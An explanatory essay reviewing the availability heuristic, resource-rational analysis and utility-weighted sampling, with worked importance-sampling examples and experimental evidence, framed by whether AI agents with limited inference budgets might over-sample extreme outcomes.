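# Should AI agents with limited inference budgets over-sample extreme outcomes?

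## What are the availability heuristic and resource rationality?

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Resource rationality is the idea that a good way of thinking makes the best use of the thinker's limited time and computation, even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Psychologists first studied availability as a source of error. Some cognitive scientists now link it to how readily people recall and imagine disasters and jackpots, and argue that a resource-rational mind should do the same. If they are right about people, similar reasoning might apply to an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own) that must decide within a few seconds or a fixed amount of computation.

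### Judging frequency by ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people answer hard questions about frequency by answering an easier one instead, which is how readily examples come to mind. For example, someone guessing a town's divorce rate thinks of divorces among acquaintances and judges the rate to be high if cases come to mind quickly. The shortcut usually works because frequent things are generally easier to remember than rare ones. People are also good at estimating how much they could bring to mind. In one experiment, students looked at nine letters for seven seconds and estimated how many words they could build from them in two minutes. Across sixteen such problems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of words students produced.

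The availability heuristic misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference. Another experiment used recorded lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

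Tversky and Kahneman link availability to good and bad outcomes only near the end of the article, and they do not test the link. They suggest that people dwell on things they badly want or fear, such as a sweepstakes win or a plane crash. Dwelling on these things makes them easier to bring to mind, so they may seem more likely than they are.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more people in the United States. The pairs were drawn from a list of 41 causes. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents, yet only 20 per cent of the students chose stroke, and on average they judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly. In a later experiment, another 74 people estimated yearly deaths from each cause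 after learning the true figure for one of them. Those given the figure for motor accidents estimated 379 deaths from botulism, a food poisoning that killed about two Americans a year, and 25,900 from heart disease, which killed 738,000.

Much of the error consisted of overestimating rare causes of death and underestimating common ones. Anyone who is unsure and guesses near the middle of the scale will make this error, whatever the causes are like. But people also erred in different directions about causes of similar frequency, which points to availability. Relative to the general trend, they guessed high for floods, tornadoes and cancer, and low for diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed to these errors. The local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths by homicide as by suicide, although suicide killed more people.

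The textbook claim that people overestimate how common vivid deaths are because the media dwell on them is less well supported than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran the same statistical test on the original American data from the 1970s and on two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage exaggerated dramatic causes of death in all three. People's judgements exaggerated them only in the American data, where the evidence for the effect was about eight to one. In each of the other two datasets, the evidence was at least four to one against it. In all three, the number of cases people could recall from their own social circles predicted their estimates. Pachur suggests that people discount examples that come readily to mind if they doubt that the source is a good guide.

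The 1978 study is good evidence that people misjudge how often lethal events occur, but only indirect evidence that high stakes are the reason. Every item on its list is a cause of death, so the items differ in how dramatic they are but hardly at all in how bad the outcome is.

### Expected utility and a handful of samples

Calling it a mistake to dwell on extremes requires some standard of good choice. The usual one is expected utility. An outcome is one way things could turn out if someone takes an action, and its utility is a number for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of the action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Take a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1, and treat the payoffs as utilities:

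$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-100) = 9 - 10 = -1$$

Refusing the bet is worth 0, so someone who maximises expected utility refuses, even though the bet pays nine times out of ten.

Two outcomes are easy to add up. A drive to work can go in countless ways, and for an action like that the sum becomes an integral over every possible outcome $o$ of the action $a$:

$$E[u \mid a] = \int p(o \mid a)\, u(o)\, do$$

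In general, nobody can compute this integral. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu start from that problem in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), and argue that favouring extremes is a good use of a limited mind. They suppose that a decision-maker estimates the integral from a few imagined or recalled outcomes, each of which is a sample. The mind runs one simulation at a time and each takes a while, so thinking time grows in proportion to the number of samples.

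The obvious way to choose the samples is to simulate outcomes as often as they would really occur and take the plain average. This is representative sampling. With $s$ samples, each drawn according to the true probabilities $p$, the estimate is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} u(o_i), \qquad o_i \sim p$$

If a person draws five samples of the bet, all five are wins with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent. The estimate is then +10, and the person takes a bet they ought to refuse. If at least one sample is a loss, the estimate is −12 or lower and they refuse. Five samples therefore lead to the wrong choice more often than not, even though the estimates average −1, the bet's true expected value, over many repetitions.

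Statisticians have two words for what is going on. Bias is the gap between the average of the estimates and the truth, and here it is zero. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average, as a mean squared distance. For one sample of this bet the variance is 1,089, and for the average of five it is a fifth of that, about 218. The expected squared error of an estimate is the sum

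$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

so a method with a little bias and much less variance can land closer to the truth than an unbiased one. With few samples, that is often a trade worth making. (A small error is only a stand-in for a good choice, though. Someone who always guessed 0 for this bet would have a squared error of 1 and no idea whether to take it.)

Representative sampling requires far more samples when catastrophes are rare. Lieder and colleagues calculate that a person relying on it would need 51 samples to refuse a game of Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six, 99.99 per cent of the time. They also consider riding a motorcycle without a helmet, assuming a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster with a utility of minus one billion. The disaster alone lowers the ride's expected utility by 1,000, which outweighs anything the rider could gain.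 The rider would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of considering it, so someone who imagines five or ten outcomes will almost never do so. Their remedy is utility-weighted sampling, which simulates each outcome in proportion to its probability times how far its utility is above or below the person's expected utility.

### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

People have long objected that real creatures can't meet the demands of expected utility theory. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, that theorists should replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. This idea is called bounded rationality. Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means searching until some option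 is good enough and then stopping. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes a person who has seven gambles to choose from and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the remaining five.

Satisficing plausibly describes a lot of behaviour, but it doesn't specify how good is good enough, or whether a different procedure would do better for the same effort. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after accounting for the time and effort spent deliberating. But working out the best way to deliberate also takes deliberation, and is often harder than the original decision.

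Computer scientists got around this problem by changing what is optimised. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), pointed out that a chess program can be certain to find the right move and still be useless, because it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. They proposed judging whole programs instead. For a given machine and kind of environment, the bounded-optimal program is the one that performs best out of all the programs the machine could run. The designer can do the optimising in advance, so the agent only has to run the result. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard can be met, and a program can meet it even if it chooses badly in particular cases.

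Lieder and Griffiths carried the idea over from machines to people. In resource-rational analysis, the score of a mental procedure $h$ is

$$E[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - E[\text{cost} \mid h]$$

that is, the expected utility of the judgement or decision it produces, minus the expected cost of the time and mental resources it takes up. The cost is there because a minute of thought on this decision is a minute less for the next one. The resource-rational procedure is the one with the highest score among those the brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths do not think people calculate any of this on the spot; in their view evolution and learning have mostly found the good procedures already. To apply the method, a researcher writes down the problem the mind has to solve, guesses which operations are available and what each costs, derives the best procedure, and compares it with what people do.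 If the two don't match, the researcher can revise the guesses and go round again.

That last step is open to an objection. If researchers can adjust their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes until the model fits, they can make a lot of odd behaviour look rational after the fact. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a tool for building models of thought, rather than as a new standard for judging people, and they write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. (The research programme now has a book, Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths's *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, from 2026.) Engineers have less to guess about a machine, because they can measure how much time and computing power it uses.

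### What an inference budget is

An AI agent's inference budget is the compute, tokens or time that it may spend before it must act. Many current agents run on language models, which read and write text in tokens, often a short word or part of a longer one. The person who deploys such an agent may cap the number of tokens or tool calls (web searches, database look-ups, test runs of code), or may need an answer within so many seconds. A chess program with a time limit for each move also has an inference budget.

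Suppose an agent is about to delete a batch of old files. It has 20,000 tokens left, and thinking through one possible outcome takes 1,000, so it can draw 20 samples. If one such deletion in a thousand destroys something irreplaceable, 20 representative samples will include that outcome about 2 per cent of the time. The conversion from tokens to samples is rough. Lieder and colleagues assume that simulations run one after another, but a computer can run many in parallel, so a limit in seconds and a limit in tokens may allow very different numbers of samples. A single tool call to check for a backup might also settle the matter better than any number of simulations.

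If the agent does have to imagine outcomes, it could spend half its samples on the disaster. Whether that is wise depends on the difference between over-sampling and over-weighting, which is easy to miss, partly because Lieder and colleagues sometimes call both "overweighting". Over-sampling means simulating an outcome more often than it would really occur. Over-weighting means letting an outcome count for more in the choice than its probability warrants. An agent that imagines a one-in-a-thousand disaster in ten samples out of twenty has over-sampled it by a factor of 500. If it then takes a plain average of the twenty, it treats the disaster as having a 50% chance and will hardly ever delete anything. If it scales the weight of those ten samples down to the disaster's true probability, it can consider the disaster in detail without exaggerating the risk.

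## Why would a mind that can imagine only a few outcomes favour extreme ones?

Lieder and colleagues derive utility-weighted sampling from a statistical method for estimating averages that depend on rare events. Readers need only fairly simple algebra to follow the derivation.

### Why representative samples miss what matters

The figure of 51 samples for Russian roulette comes from a short calculation. Lieder and colleagues give survival a utility of 1, for the thrill, and death a utility of minus one billion. A single imagined death is enough to make the average negative, so a person who samples representatively will play only if every sample misses it. Each sample misses with probability 5/6, and $s$ samples all miss with probability

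$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^s$$

This is just above one in 10,000 for 50 samples and just below it for 51. Setting $(1-10^{-6})^n$ equal to a half gives the figure of almost 700,000 for the motorcycle disaster.

Measuring a rare risk takes even more samples than noticing it. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, shows that estimating a small probability $\varepsilon$ to within about 10 per cent takes roughly $100/\varepsilon$ representative samples. For the motorcycle disaster, that means 100 million samples. Thinking for a little longer won't help much. The alternative is to keep the number of samples small and choose them differently.

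### Importance sampling

Engineers run into the same difficulty when they estimate the chance of a blackout, as do actuaries who estimate the chance that an insurance company fails. One solution is importance sampling, which means simulating outcomes from a different distribution and correcting with weights. The substitute distribution is the importance distribution, $q$. An outcome's importance weight is its true probability divided by its probability under $q$:

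$$w(o) = \frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

Take the bet from the previous section, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1. Suppose a person imagines winning and losing equally often. Wins are then too rare among the samples and get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while losses are too common and get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is the average of the weighted utilities:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} w(o_j)\,u(o_j), \qquad o_j \sim q$$

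Each imagined win adds 18 to the sum and each imagined loss subtracts 20. The two are equally common, so the estimates are unbiased, averaging the bet's true expected utility of −1. The variance of a single sample is 361, compared with 1,089 for representative sampling.

A badly chosen importance distribution can make an estimate worse. In Owen's example, a software project with ten tasks would take 15 days if everything went to plan. With random delays it takes about 18 days on average, and only 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations ran past 70 days. Owen first made every task four times as long in the simulations and corrected for this with weights. This produced many extreme outcomes, but most of them carried very little weight. One simulation had 43 per cent of the total, so the 10,000 runs were worth about as much as five equally weighted ones. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on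 the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. This cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200 and put the chance of running past 70 days at about 3 in 100,000.

Ordinary importance sampling has a further drawback as a model of the mind, which is that the weights require exact probabilities. People may have a feeling that one outcome is nine times as likely as another without being able to put a number on either. The self-normalised estimate gets around this by dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights:

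$$\hat{U} = \frac{\sum_{j} w(o_j)\,u(o_j)}{\sum_{j} w(o_j)}$$

If every weight is wrong by the same factor, the factor cancels, so relative probabilities are enough. Lieder and colleagues use this version.

The self-normalised estimate is biased when samples are few. With a single sample, the weight cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the estimate is the utility of whatever came to mind. Someone who imagines winning and losing the bet equally often, and stops after one sample, will estimate +10 half the time and −100 the other half. Those estimates average −45, far below the bet's expected utility of −1, because over-sampling the loss has given it too much weight. Llorente and Martino (2025) point out in *Optimality in importance sampling* that a self-normalised estimate always lies between the lowest and highest values sampled. This protects against absurd answers, but it also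 means that a person who has imagined only the disaster has no way to discount it.

### The distribution with the least variance

Lieder and colleagues next work out which importance distribution is best for making decisions. The loss from a wrong choice about whether to act is never larger than the error in the estimate behind it. For example, if an action would bring a gain of 5, someone who turns it down must have estimated its value at zero or less, so the estimate was off by at least 5. Lieder and colleagues therefore look for the distribution with the smallest expected squared error. The squared bias shrinks in proportion to $1/s^2$ and the variance only in proportion to $1/s$, so they ignore the bias and minimise the variance. This step assumes many samples, although the theory is about minds that draw only a few.

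For a self-normalised estimate, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{U}) \approx \frac{1}{s}\,E_q\!\left[\,\big(w(o)\,|u(o)-E[u]|\big)^2\,\right]$$

where $E_q$ means the average when outcomes come from $q$. LLorente and Martino find the minimum from the fact that an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. Here the numbers are $w(o)\,|u(o)-E[u]|$, and their average does not depend on $q$, because multiplying by the weights turns an average over $q$ back into an average over $p$. The variance is therefore lowest when $w(o)\,|u(o)-E[u]|$ is the same for every outcome, and that requires

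$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o)-E[u]|$$

Under utility-weighted sampling, even very common outcomes get few samples if their utility is close to the average, because leaving them out would hardly change the answer.

For the bet, winning scores 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and losing scores 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, so the best split is half and half. This holds for any action with two possible outcomes, because deviations above and below the average always balance when weighted by probability. Even a disaster with a probability of one in a million should get half the samples, 500,000 times its actual share. With many samples, the best importance distribution cuts the variance by more when the disaster is rarer, by a factor of about 2.8 for the bet and about 250,000 for the one-in-a-million disaster.

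The formula is circular because it contains $E[u]$, the action's expected utility, which is what the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest replacing it with the average utility of past decisions in similar situations, which the brain's dopamine system appears to track. The person could also start with a guess and update it after each sample. Llorente and Martino describe statistical methods that do this, and Lieder and colleagues leave open whether people do the same.

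The simplest replacement is zero. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, in *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, a conference paper from 2014, reason that before thinking about an action one has no grounds to expect it to be good rather than bad. If $u(o)$ stands for the gain or loss compared with doing nothing, the distribution becomes

$$\tilde{q}(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o)|$$

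This basic form of utility-weighted sampling works well when the action's expected utility is not too far from zero. If every outcome is a gain between 990 and 1,010, the values $|u(o)|$ are nearly equal and the method reduces to representative sampling. Whether an outcome counts as extreme therefore depends on where the person sets the zero.

In Russian roulette, death now takes up more than 99.99 per cent of the samples, so one sample is almost always enough to make the player refuse. In the motorcycle example, a single sample will be the disaster at least 99.85 per cent of the time. These shares depend on the probability of the loss as well as its size. Suppose the ride is worth 1 if nothing goes wrong. If the disaster had a chance of one in a billion, it would take up half the samples, and the ride's expected utility would be almost exactly zero. At one in a trillion, it would take up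 one sample in a thousand, so the rider would nearly always set off, which would be the right choice.

The numerical estimates are much worse than the decisions based on them. A person who imagines death once values a game of Russian roulette at minus one billion, six times worse than its true expected utility. For the motorcycle ride, the same procedure exaggerates the expected loss by a factor of a million. Lieder and colleagues call the bias in the roulette case beneficial because it makes the right choice easier to reach. That is fair for a yes-or-no choice with an obvious answer, but the bias would not help someone decide how much to spend on a helmet.

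### Counting good and bad outcomes

A mind that uses utility-weighted sampling does not have to calculate the estimate. If $z$ is the sum of $p(o)\,|u(o)|$ over all outcomes, each importance weight is

$$w(o) = \frac{p(o)}{\tilde{q}(o)} = \frac{z}{|u(o)|}$$

Multiplying this by $u(o)$ leaves $+z$ for a good outcome and $-z$ for a bad one. The unknown $z$ then cancels from the self-normalised estimate, which becomes

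$$\hat{U} = \frac{\sum_j \text{sign}(u(o_j))}{\sum_j 1/|u(o_j)|}$$

where the sign is +1 for a gain and −1 for a loss. The bottom line is always positive, so the estimate is positive exactly when more good outcomes than bad ones have come to mind. All the person has to do is imagine a few outcomes, count the good and the bad, and act if the good ones win.

A fatal crash and a mild annoyance can get one vote each because the crash comes to mind so readily that its severity is already reflected in how often it is imagined. Under $\tilde{q}$ the average vote is $E[u]/z$, so the votes lean in favour of an action exactly when its expected utility is positive. Adding up the imagined utilities instead would count the stakes twice. If the samples were representative, counting votes would ignore the stakes, and someone who did that with five samples would take the bet 99 per cent of the time.

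With utility-weighted sampling, each sample has a 10/19 chance of being a loss, which counts as a vote against the bet, and a 9/19 chance of being a win. The majority of five votes is against the bet about 55 per cent of the time, whereas averaging five representative samples leads to refusing it 41 per cent of the time. The improvement is modest, and because the decision is close, a mistake does little harm.

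If the person measures outcomes from a past average $\bar{u}$ instead of from zero, a majority of good votes shows only that the estimate is above $\bar{u}$. For someone who usually does well, an action can fall below $\bar{u}$ and still be better than doing nothing.

The zero version has another flaw, which more sampling cannot remove. Owen notes that self-normalised importance sampling must leave some chance of drawing every possible outcome, including those that contribute nothing to the sum. Utility-weighted sampling breaks this rule because it never draws an outcome with a utility of exactly zero. A person offered a free ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning 10, and otherwise nothing, imagines only the win and values the ticket at 10, although it is worth 1. They are right to accept it as a gift, but they might also pay 5 for it. Including the price in the outcomes fixes this.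 Winning is then a gain of 5 and not winning is a loss of 5, so 90 per cent of the samples are losses and the person turns the ticket down.

### Choosing between two options

Most choices are between alternatives, and what matters then is how much the alternatives differ. Someone deciding between a bus and a taxi to the airport gains nothing by picturing the plane crashing. It would be a catastrophe, but an equal one either way. Lieder and colleagues therefore give a second version of the method in which each sample is a pair of outcomes, one for each option:

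$$\tilde{q}(o_1, o_2) \propto p(o_1, o_2)\,|u(o_1)-u(o_2)|$$

The person imagines a few situations, notes which option does better in each, and picks the one that does better more often. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths illustrate this in *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources* with the choice between a shirt and a jacket. The jacket is better in rain and wind, and the shirt is better in sunshine, so a person who imagines all three picks the jacket. Each imagined situation compares both options, so the person doesn't have to work out the value of each one separately.

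Lieder and colleagues also compare two lottery tickets. The first has a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise loses $1, and the second has a 10 per cent chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise loses $100. If the draws are independent and utility equals dollars, the samples divide as follows.

| Event | Probability | Ticket 1 minus ticket 2 | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 0.1% | $0 | 0% |
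| Only ticket 1 wins | 0.9% | +$1,100 | 5.0% |
| Only ticket 2 wins | 9.9% | −$1,001 | 50.3% |
| Both lose | 89.1% | +$99 | 44.7% |

The event in which both tickets win never comes to mind, although it involves the most money. The two events in which only one ticket wins are over-sampled the most, by a factor of more than five. Lieder and colleagues imagine a buyer who thinks of four events, finds that three favour the first ticket, and buys it. The second ticket is worth slightly more, at $10.00 against $9.01. Sampled events favour each ticket almost equally often, so a buyer who samples only four will often pick the wrong one, but the mistake costs only 99 cents on average.

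Another of their examples has a clearer answer. A ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning $99 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1, and the alternative is $1 for certain. The ticket is worth $9 on average, so a person who cares about expected value should take it. Compared with the certain dollar, winning is $98 better and losing is $2 worse. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 for winning and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for losing, so winning comes to mind with probability

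$$\frac{9.8}{9.8+1.8} \approx 84.5\%$$

(The main text of the manuscript gives 86 per cent, which does not match its own later figures.)

A person who draws two utility-weighted samples of the ticket's outcome will imagine two wins with probability 71.4 per cent, one win and one loss with probability 26.2 per cent, and two losses with probability 2.4 per cent. If they toss a coin to break ties, they choose the ticket 84.5 per cent of the time, the same as with one sample. A third sample raises this to about 93.5 per cent. Two representative samples would include a win only 19 per cent of the time, and the person would otherwise take the dollar.

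### How memory could do the weighting

Lieder and colleagues propose that the brain weights outcomes by extremity when it stores experiences, which would explain how a person could sample in proportion to $p(o)\,|u(o)|$ without first knowing every outcome's probability and utility. A person who already knew those could calculate the expected utility directly. In their account, each event leaves a memory trace whose strength is proportional to $|u(o)-\bar{u}|$, the distance between the event's utility and a reference point set by past experience. When the person later considers the same action, outcomes come to mind in proportion to the total strength of their traces. That total depends on how often an outcome occurred and how extreme it was, so recall follows $p(o)\,|u(o)-\bar{u}|$ without any calculation at the time of the decision.

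Their example is a gambler who has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. If the reference point is the gambler's average result, a loss of about 26 cents a game, each losing trace has a strength of about 0.74 and the winning trace about 1,000. The 1,345 losing traces also add up to about 1,000. The jackpot is therefore as likely to come to mind as a loss, even though it happened only once in 1,346 games.

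The gambler then has to correct for this. Suppose the gambler recalls three losses and two jackpots. A plain average would value the next game at about $399. Weighting each memory by $1/|u(o)-\bar{u}|$ gives an estimated loss of about 50 cents, which is much closer to the truth. But the correction cannot help if all five memories are jackpots, which happens one time in 32.

Utility-weighted recall does not always lead to better choices. Five representative memories would almost always be five losses, so this gambler would correctly leave. With utility-weighted recall, the estimate is positive half the time, and the gambler stays. Representative recall does better here partly by luck, because the gambler would leave just as readily if the jackpot were $2,000 and the machine were worth playing.

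Lieder and colleagues also describe how the traces could build up. Let $m(a,o)$ be the strength of the link between an action $a$ and an outcome $o$. It starts at zero, and each time the action leads to that outcome it changes to

$$m(a,o) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\big(m(a,o)+\alpha\,|u(o)-\bar{u}|\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $\gamma$ a forgetting rate. Links from the same action to outcomes that did not occur fade by the factor $1-\gamma$. Meanwhile the reference point moves a little towards each new result. The difference $u(o)-\bar{u}$ is a reward prediction error, a measure of how much better or worse things went than expected. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine carries a signal of this kind and that larger rewards strengthen memories through it. This makes the mechanism plausible, but Lieder and colleagues present the learning rule as a proof of principle and expect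 the details to change.

If the mechanism is right, whether an outcome counts as extreme depends on what the person expected at the time. Someone who hoped for a large reward and received nothing will remember that strongly, while someone who expected nothing will barely register it. Such memories could mislead a person who later faces the same action with different things at stake.

The mechanism also explains why people would misjudge frequencies. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths suggest that the mind reuses its decision-making samples when someone asks how common an event is, because evolution rewarded good decisions more than accurate statistics. If gamblers with the history above each recalled five games and applied the weights, their guesses at the frequency of jackpots would average about 3.2 per cent, compared with a true figure of 0.07 per cent. Nearly all the excess would come from the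 few who recalled only jackpots, and it would shrink if each gambler recalled more games. On this account, the sampling that improves people's decisions also makes their beliefs somewhat less accurate than they could be.

The memory mechanism has trouble with rare disasters, which the theory was meant to explain. A person who has ridden a motorcycle a thousand times without a crash has no memory of one to strengthen, so under the learning rule a crash would never come to mind. Lieder and colleagues use this to explain why people often neglect rare events when they learn the odds from experience. To think of a crash, the rider would have to hear of other people's accidents or work out that one could happen, and the learning rule covers neither.

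### Salience theory and regret theory

The learning rule stores the outcomes of each action separately, so it fits the version of the method that evaluates one action at a time. When people choose between gambles described to them, Lieder and colleagues conjecture that large differences between the payoffs attract attention and so come to mind more often. Salience theory, which the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed in 2012, similarly holds that people pay more attention to pairs of very different payoffs than to pairs of similar ones. Lieder and colleagues see the main difference as that salience theory describes only choices between described gambles, while utility-weighted sampling also offers a reason for the pattern and extends it to memory, frequency judgements and learning from experience.

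Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, explains similar choices by the regret people expect to feel if they miss the better outcome. That regret changes how good or bad each result is for them. Someone who turns down the $99 ticket and sees it win would miss out on the $98 difference and also feel regret. In utility-weighted sampling, the missed prize keeps its ordinary value but comes to mind more often than its probability warrants. Disappointment theory, like regret theory, changes the utilities, but in it people compare a result with what they expected from the gamble instead of with the other option.

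Fear of regret and over-sampling can both lead someone to buy the ticket, so a single choice may not show which account is right. The accounts differ more clearly over what happens when people think for longer. Anticipated regret is part of what a person cares about, so there is no reason for it to fade with more thought. In utility-weighted sampling, the bias in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, as long as every outcome has some chance of coming to mind.

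## Do people's judgements and choices fit this account?

If people imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability times their extremity, they should recall extreme events first, overestimate how common they are and give them too much weight in risky choices. Experiments confirm much of this for outcomes that are equally likely. The account does worse when extreme outcomes are also rare, although it was meant to explain rare disasters.

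### Judging how common extreme events are

Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online and asked them how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, from headaches to murder. Participants also rated how extreme each event was, from 0 to 100, and could earn up to $2 for accurate estimates. Two of the events, including being elected president, were attention checks, and the researchers excluded the 22 people who failed at least one.

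The more extreme people found an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency. Across the remaining 37 events, the rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The average estimate for murder, which people rated the most extreme event, was about 160 times the true figure, and the estimate for suicide was about ten times too high. People underestimated headaches by 4 per cent and moving home by 52 per cent.

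The extreme events were also mostly the rare ones. The rank correlation between extremity and frequency was −0.67, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of extremity from that of rarity. As in the 1978 study of causes of death, guessing near the middle of the scale would be enough to inflate estimates for rare events. Rare events also leave more room for overestimation. People can overestimate something that happens to half of all adults by at most a factor of two, but they can overestimate murder by a factor of thousands. If rarity and overestimation had a rank correlation of 0.69, that alone would produce the whole effect, because 0.67 × 0.69 is about 0.46.

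### Doors with equally likely outcomes

Madan's doctoral thesis, *The influence of reward value on memory and decision making* (2014), reports two experiments with Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch that avoid this problem. In the first, participants chose repeatedly between pictures of doors. One door always paid 20 points, and another paid 40 or nothing with equal probability. Two more doors worked the same way with losses. After six blocks of 48 choices, participants named the first outcome that came to mind for each door and estimated how often each outcome had occurred. The 40-point outcome was as common as the zero, so rarity could not explain why people remembered it better or thought it more frequent.

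The second experiment added 40 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points. The 72 participants chose between a guaranteed 60 and a gamble on 40 or 80, or between a guaranteed 20 and a gamble on 0 or 40. When they thought of the better gamble, 37 people named 80 first and 24 named 40. For the worse gamble, 58 named 0 and only 4 named 40. By the last block, people took the better gamble 55 per cent of the time and the worse one 14 per cent of the time, although each gamble was worth the same on average as its safe alternative.

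Memory and choice were also related from person to person. Those who first thought of 80 took the better gamble more often than those who first thought of 40 (a correlation of 0.58), and those who first thought of 0 were more likely to avoid the worse gamble. We would expect this if people choose by sampling their memories. But Madan points out that the effects on memory and choice could have a common cause, such as extreme outcomes standing out more when they occur.

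These results rule out explanations based on probability alone. In the original version of prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, the weight people give an outcome depends on its probability, not its size. The theory therefore cannot explain why people overweight one outcome of a fifty-fifty gamble and underweight the other.

The details fit utility-weighted sampling less well. Participants remembered the worst outcome (0) much more strongly than the best (80), although both are equally far from the middle of the range. Madan suggests that bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, but the sampling theory doesn't include this asymmetry. The frequency estimates also raise a difficulty. Lieder and colleagues' basic model predicts that people will think the better gamble paid 80 about 87.5 per cent of the time. Their more detailed learning model lowers this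 to 56 per cent, against 43 per cent for the 40-point outcome, and they count the difference as a correct prediction. But Madan's participants judged the two outcomes about equally frequent.

The basic effect on choice has replicated well. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011) had already shown that people take more risks for gains than for losses when they learn from experience, and that the same people do the reverse when they read a description of the odds. In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* (2025), Guo, Simonsen and colleagues taught 277 people a similar task and tested them after delays of up to seven days. Participants were still more willing to gamble for gains than for losses. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) reports the same preference in two further experiments and finds that extreme outcomes come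 to mind first. An early run of wins had no lasting effect on choices once the odds were rebalanced.

### Gambles with stated odds

Lieder and colleagues also applied the model to gambles with stated odds, using data from the Technion choice prediction competition. Researchers fitted their models to one set of choices and then predicted how often people would take the risky option in 60 new problems. Utility-weighted sampling had a mean squared error of 0.0266, or a typical miss of about 16 percentage points. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, had an error of 0.0837, or about 29 points. The best models had errors of about 0.012, or 11 points.

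Some of utility-weighted sampling's advantage over cumulative prospect theory probably has little to do with extremes. Cumulative prospect theory predicted which option most people would prefer in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for utility-weighted sampling, but it did worse at predicting how often people would choose each option. A version of it with added randomness and rescaled payoffs had the lowest error of all, 0.0116. The sampling model has randomness built in, and if anything it has too much, since it predicted that people would take the risky option 66 per cent of the time in problems where they took it 79 per cent of the time. Its main attraction is that Lieder and colleagues derived it from an argument about how people should think, whereas most of its competitors were designed to fit known patterns of choice.

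One such pattern is the Allais paradox. People choose between two lotteries that each have a 66 per cent chance of paying the same amount, $z$. The first also has a 33 per cent chance of paying $2,500 and a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing. The second also has a 34 per cent chance of paying $2,400. When $z$ is $2,400, the second lottery pays $2,400 for certain, and most people choose it. When $z$ is zero, most people choose the first. Someone who maximised expected utility would never switch, because $z$ adds the same amount to the expected utility of both lotteries.

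The fitted model, which draws ten samples, predicts that people will choose the second lottery 56 per cent of the time when $z$ is $2,400 and the first lottery 50.4 per cent of the time when $z$ is zero. Both predictions are in the right direction, but the switch is much smaller than the one psychologists have observed. Lieder and colleagues explain the switch by over-sampling. When $z$ is $2,400, the first lottery has a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing, which would leave the person $2,400 worse off than the second lottery would, and this outcome makes up 42 per cent of the samples.

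However, over-sampling alone does not produce the paradox. The other 58 per cent of the samples favour the first lottery by $100 each, so a person who drew ten samples and counted them correctly would choose it about 69 per cent of the time. Most people choose the other one. The fitted model reproduces their choice because it adds random noise, with a standard deviation of about $426, to the value of every prize. Noise of that size often makes a $100 advantage look like a disadvantage but almost never hides a $2,400 loss.

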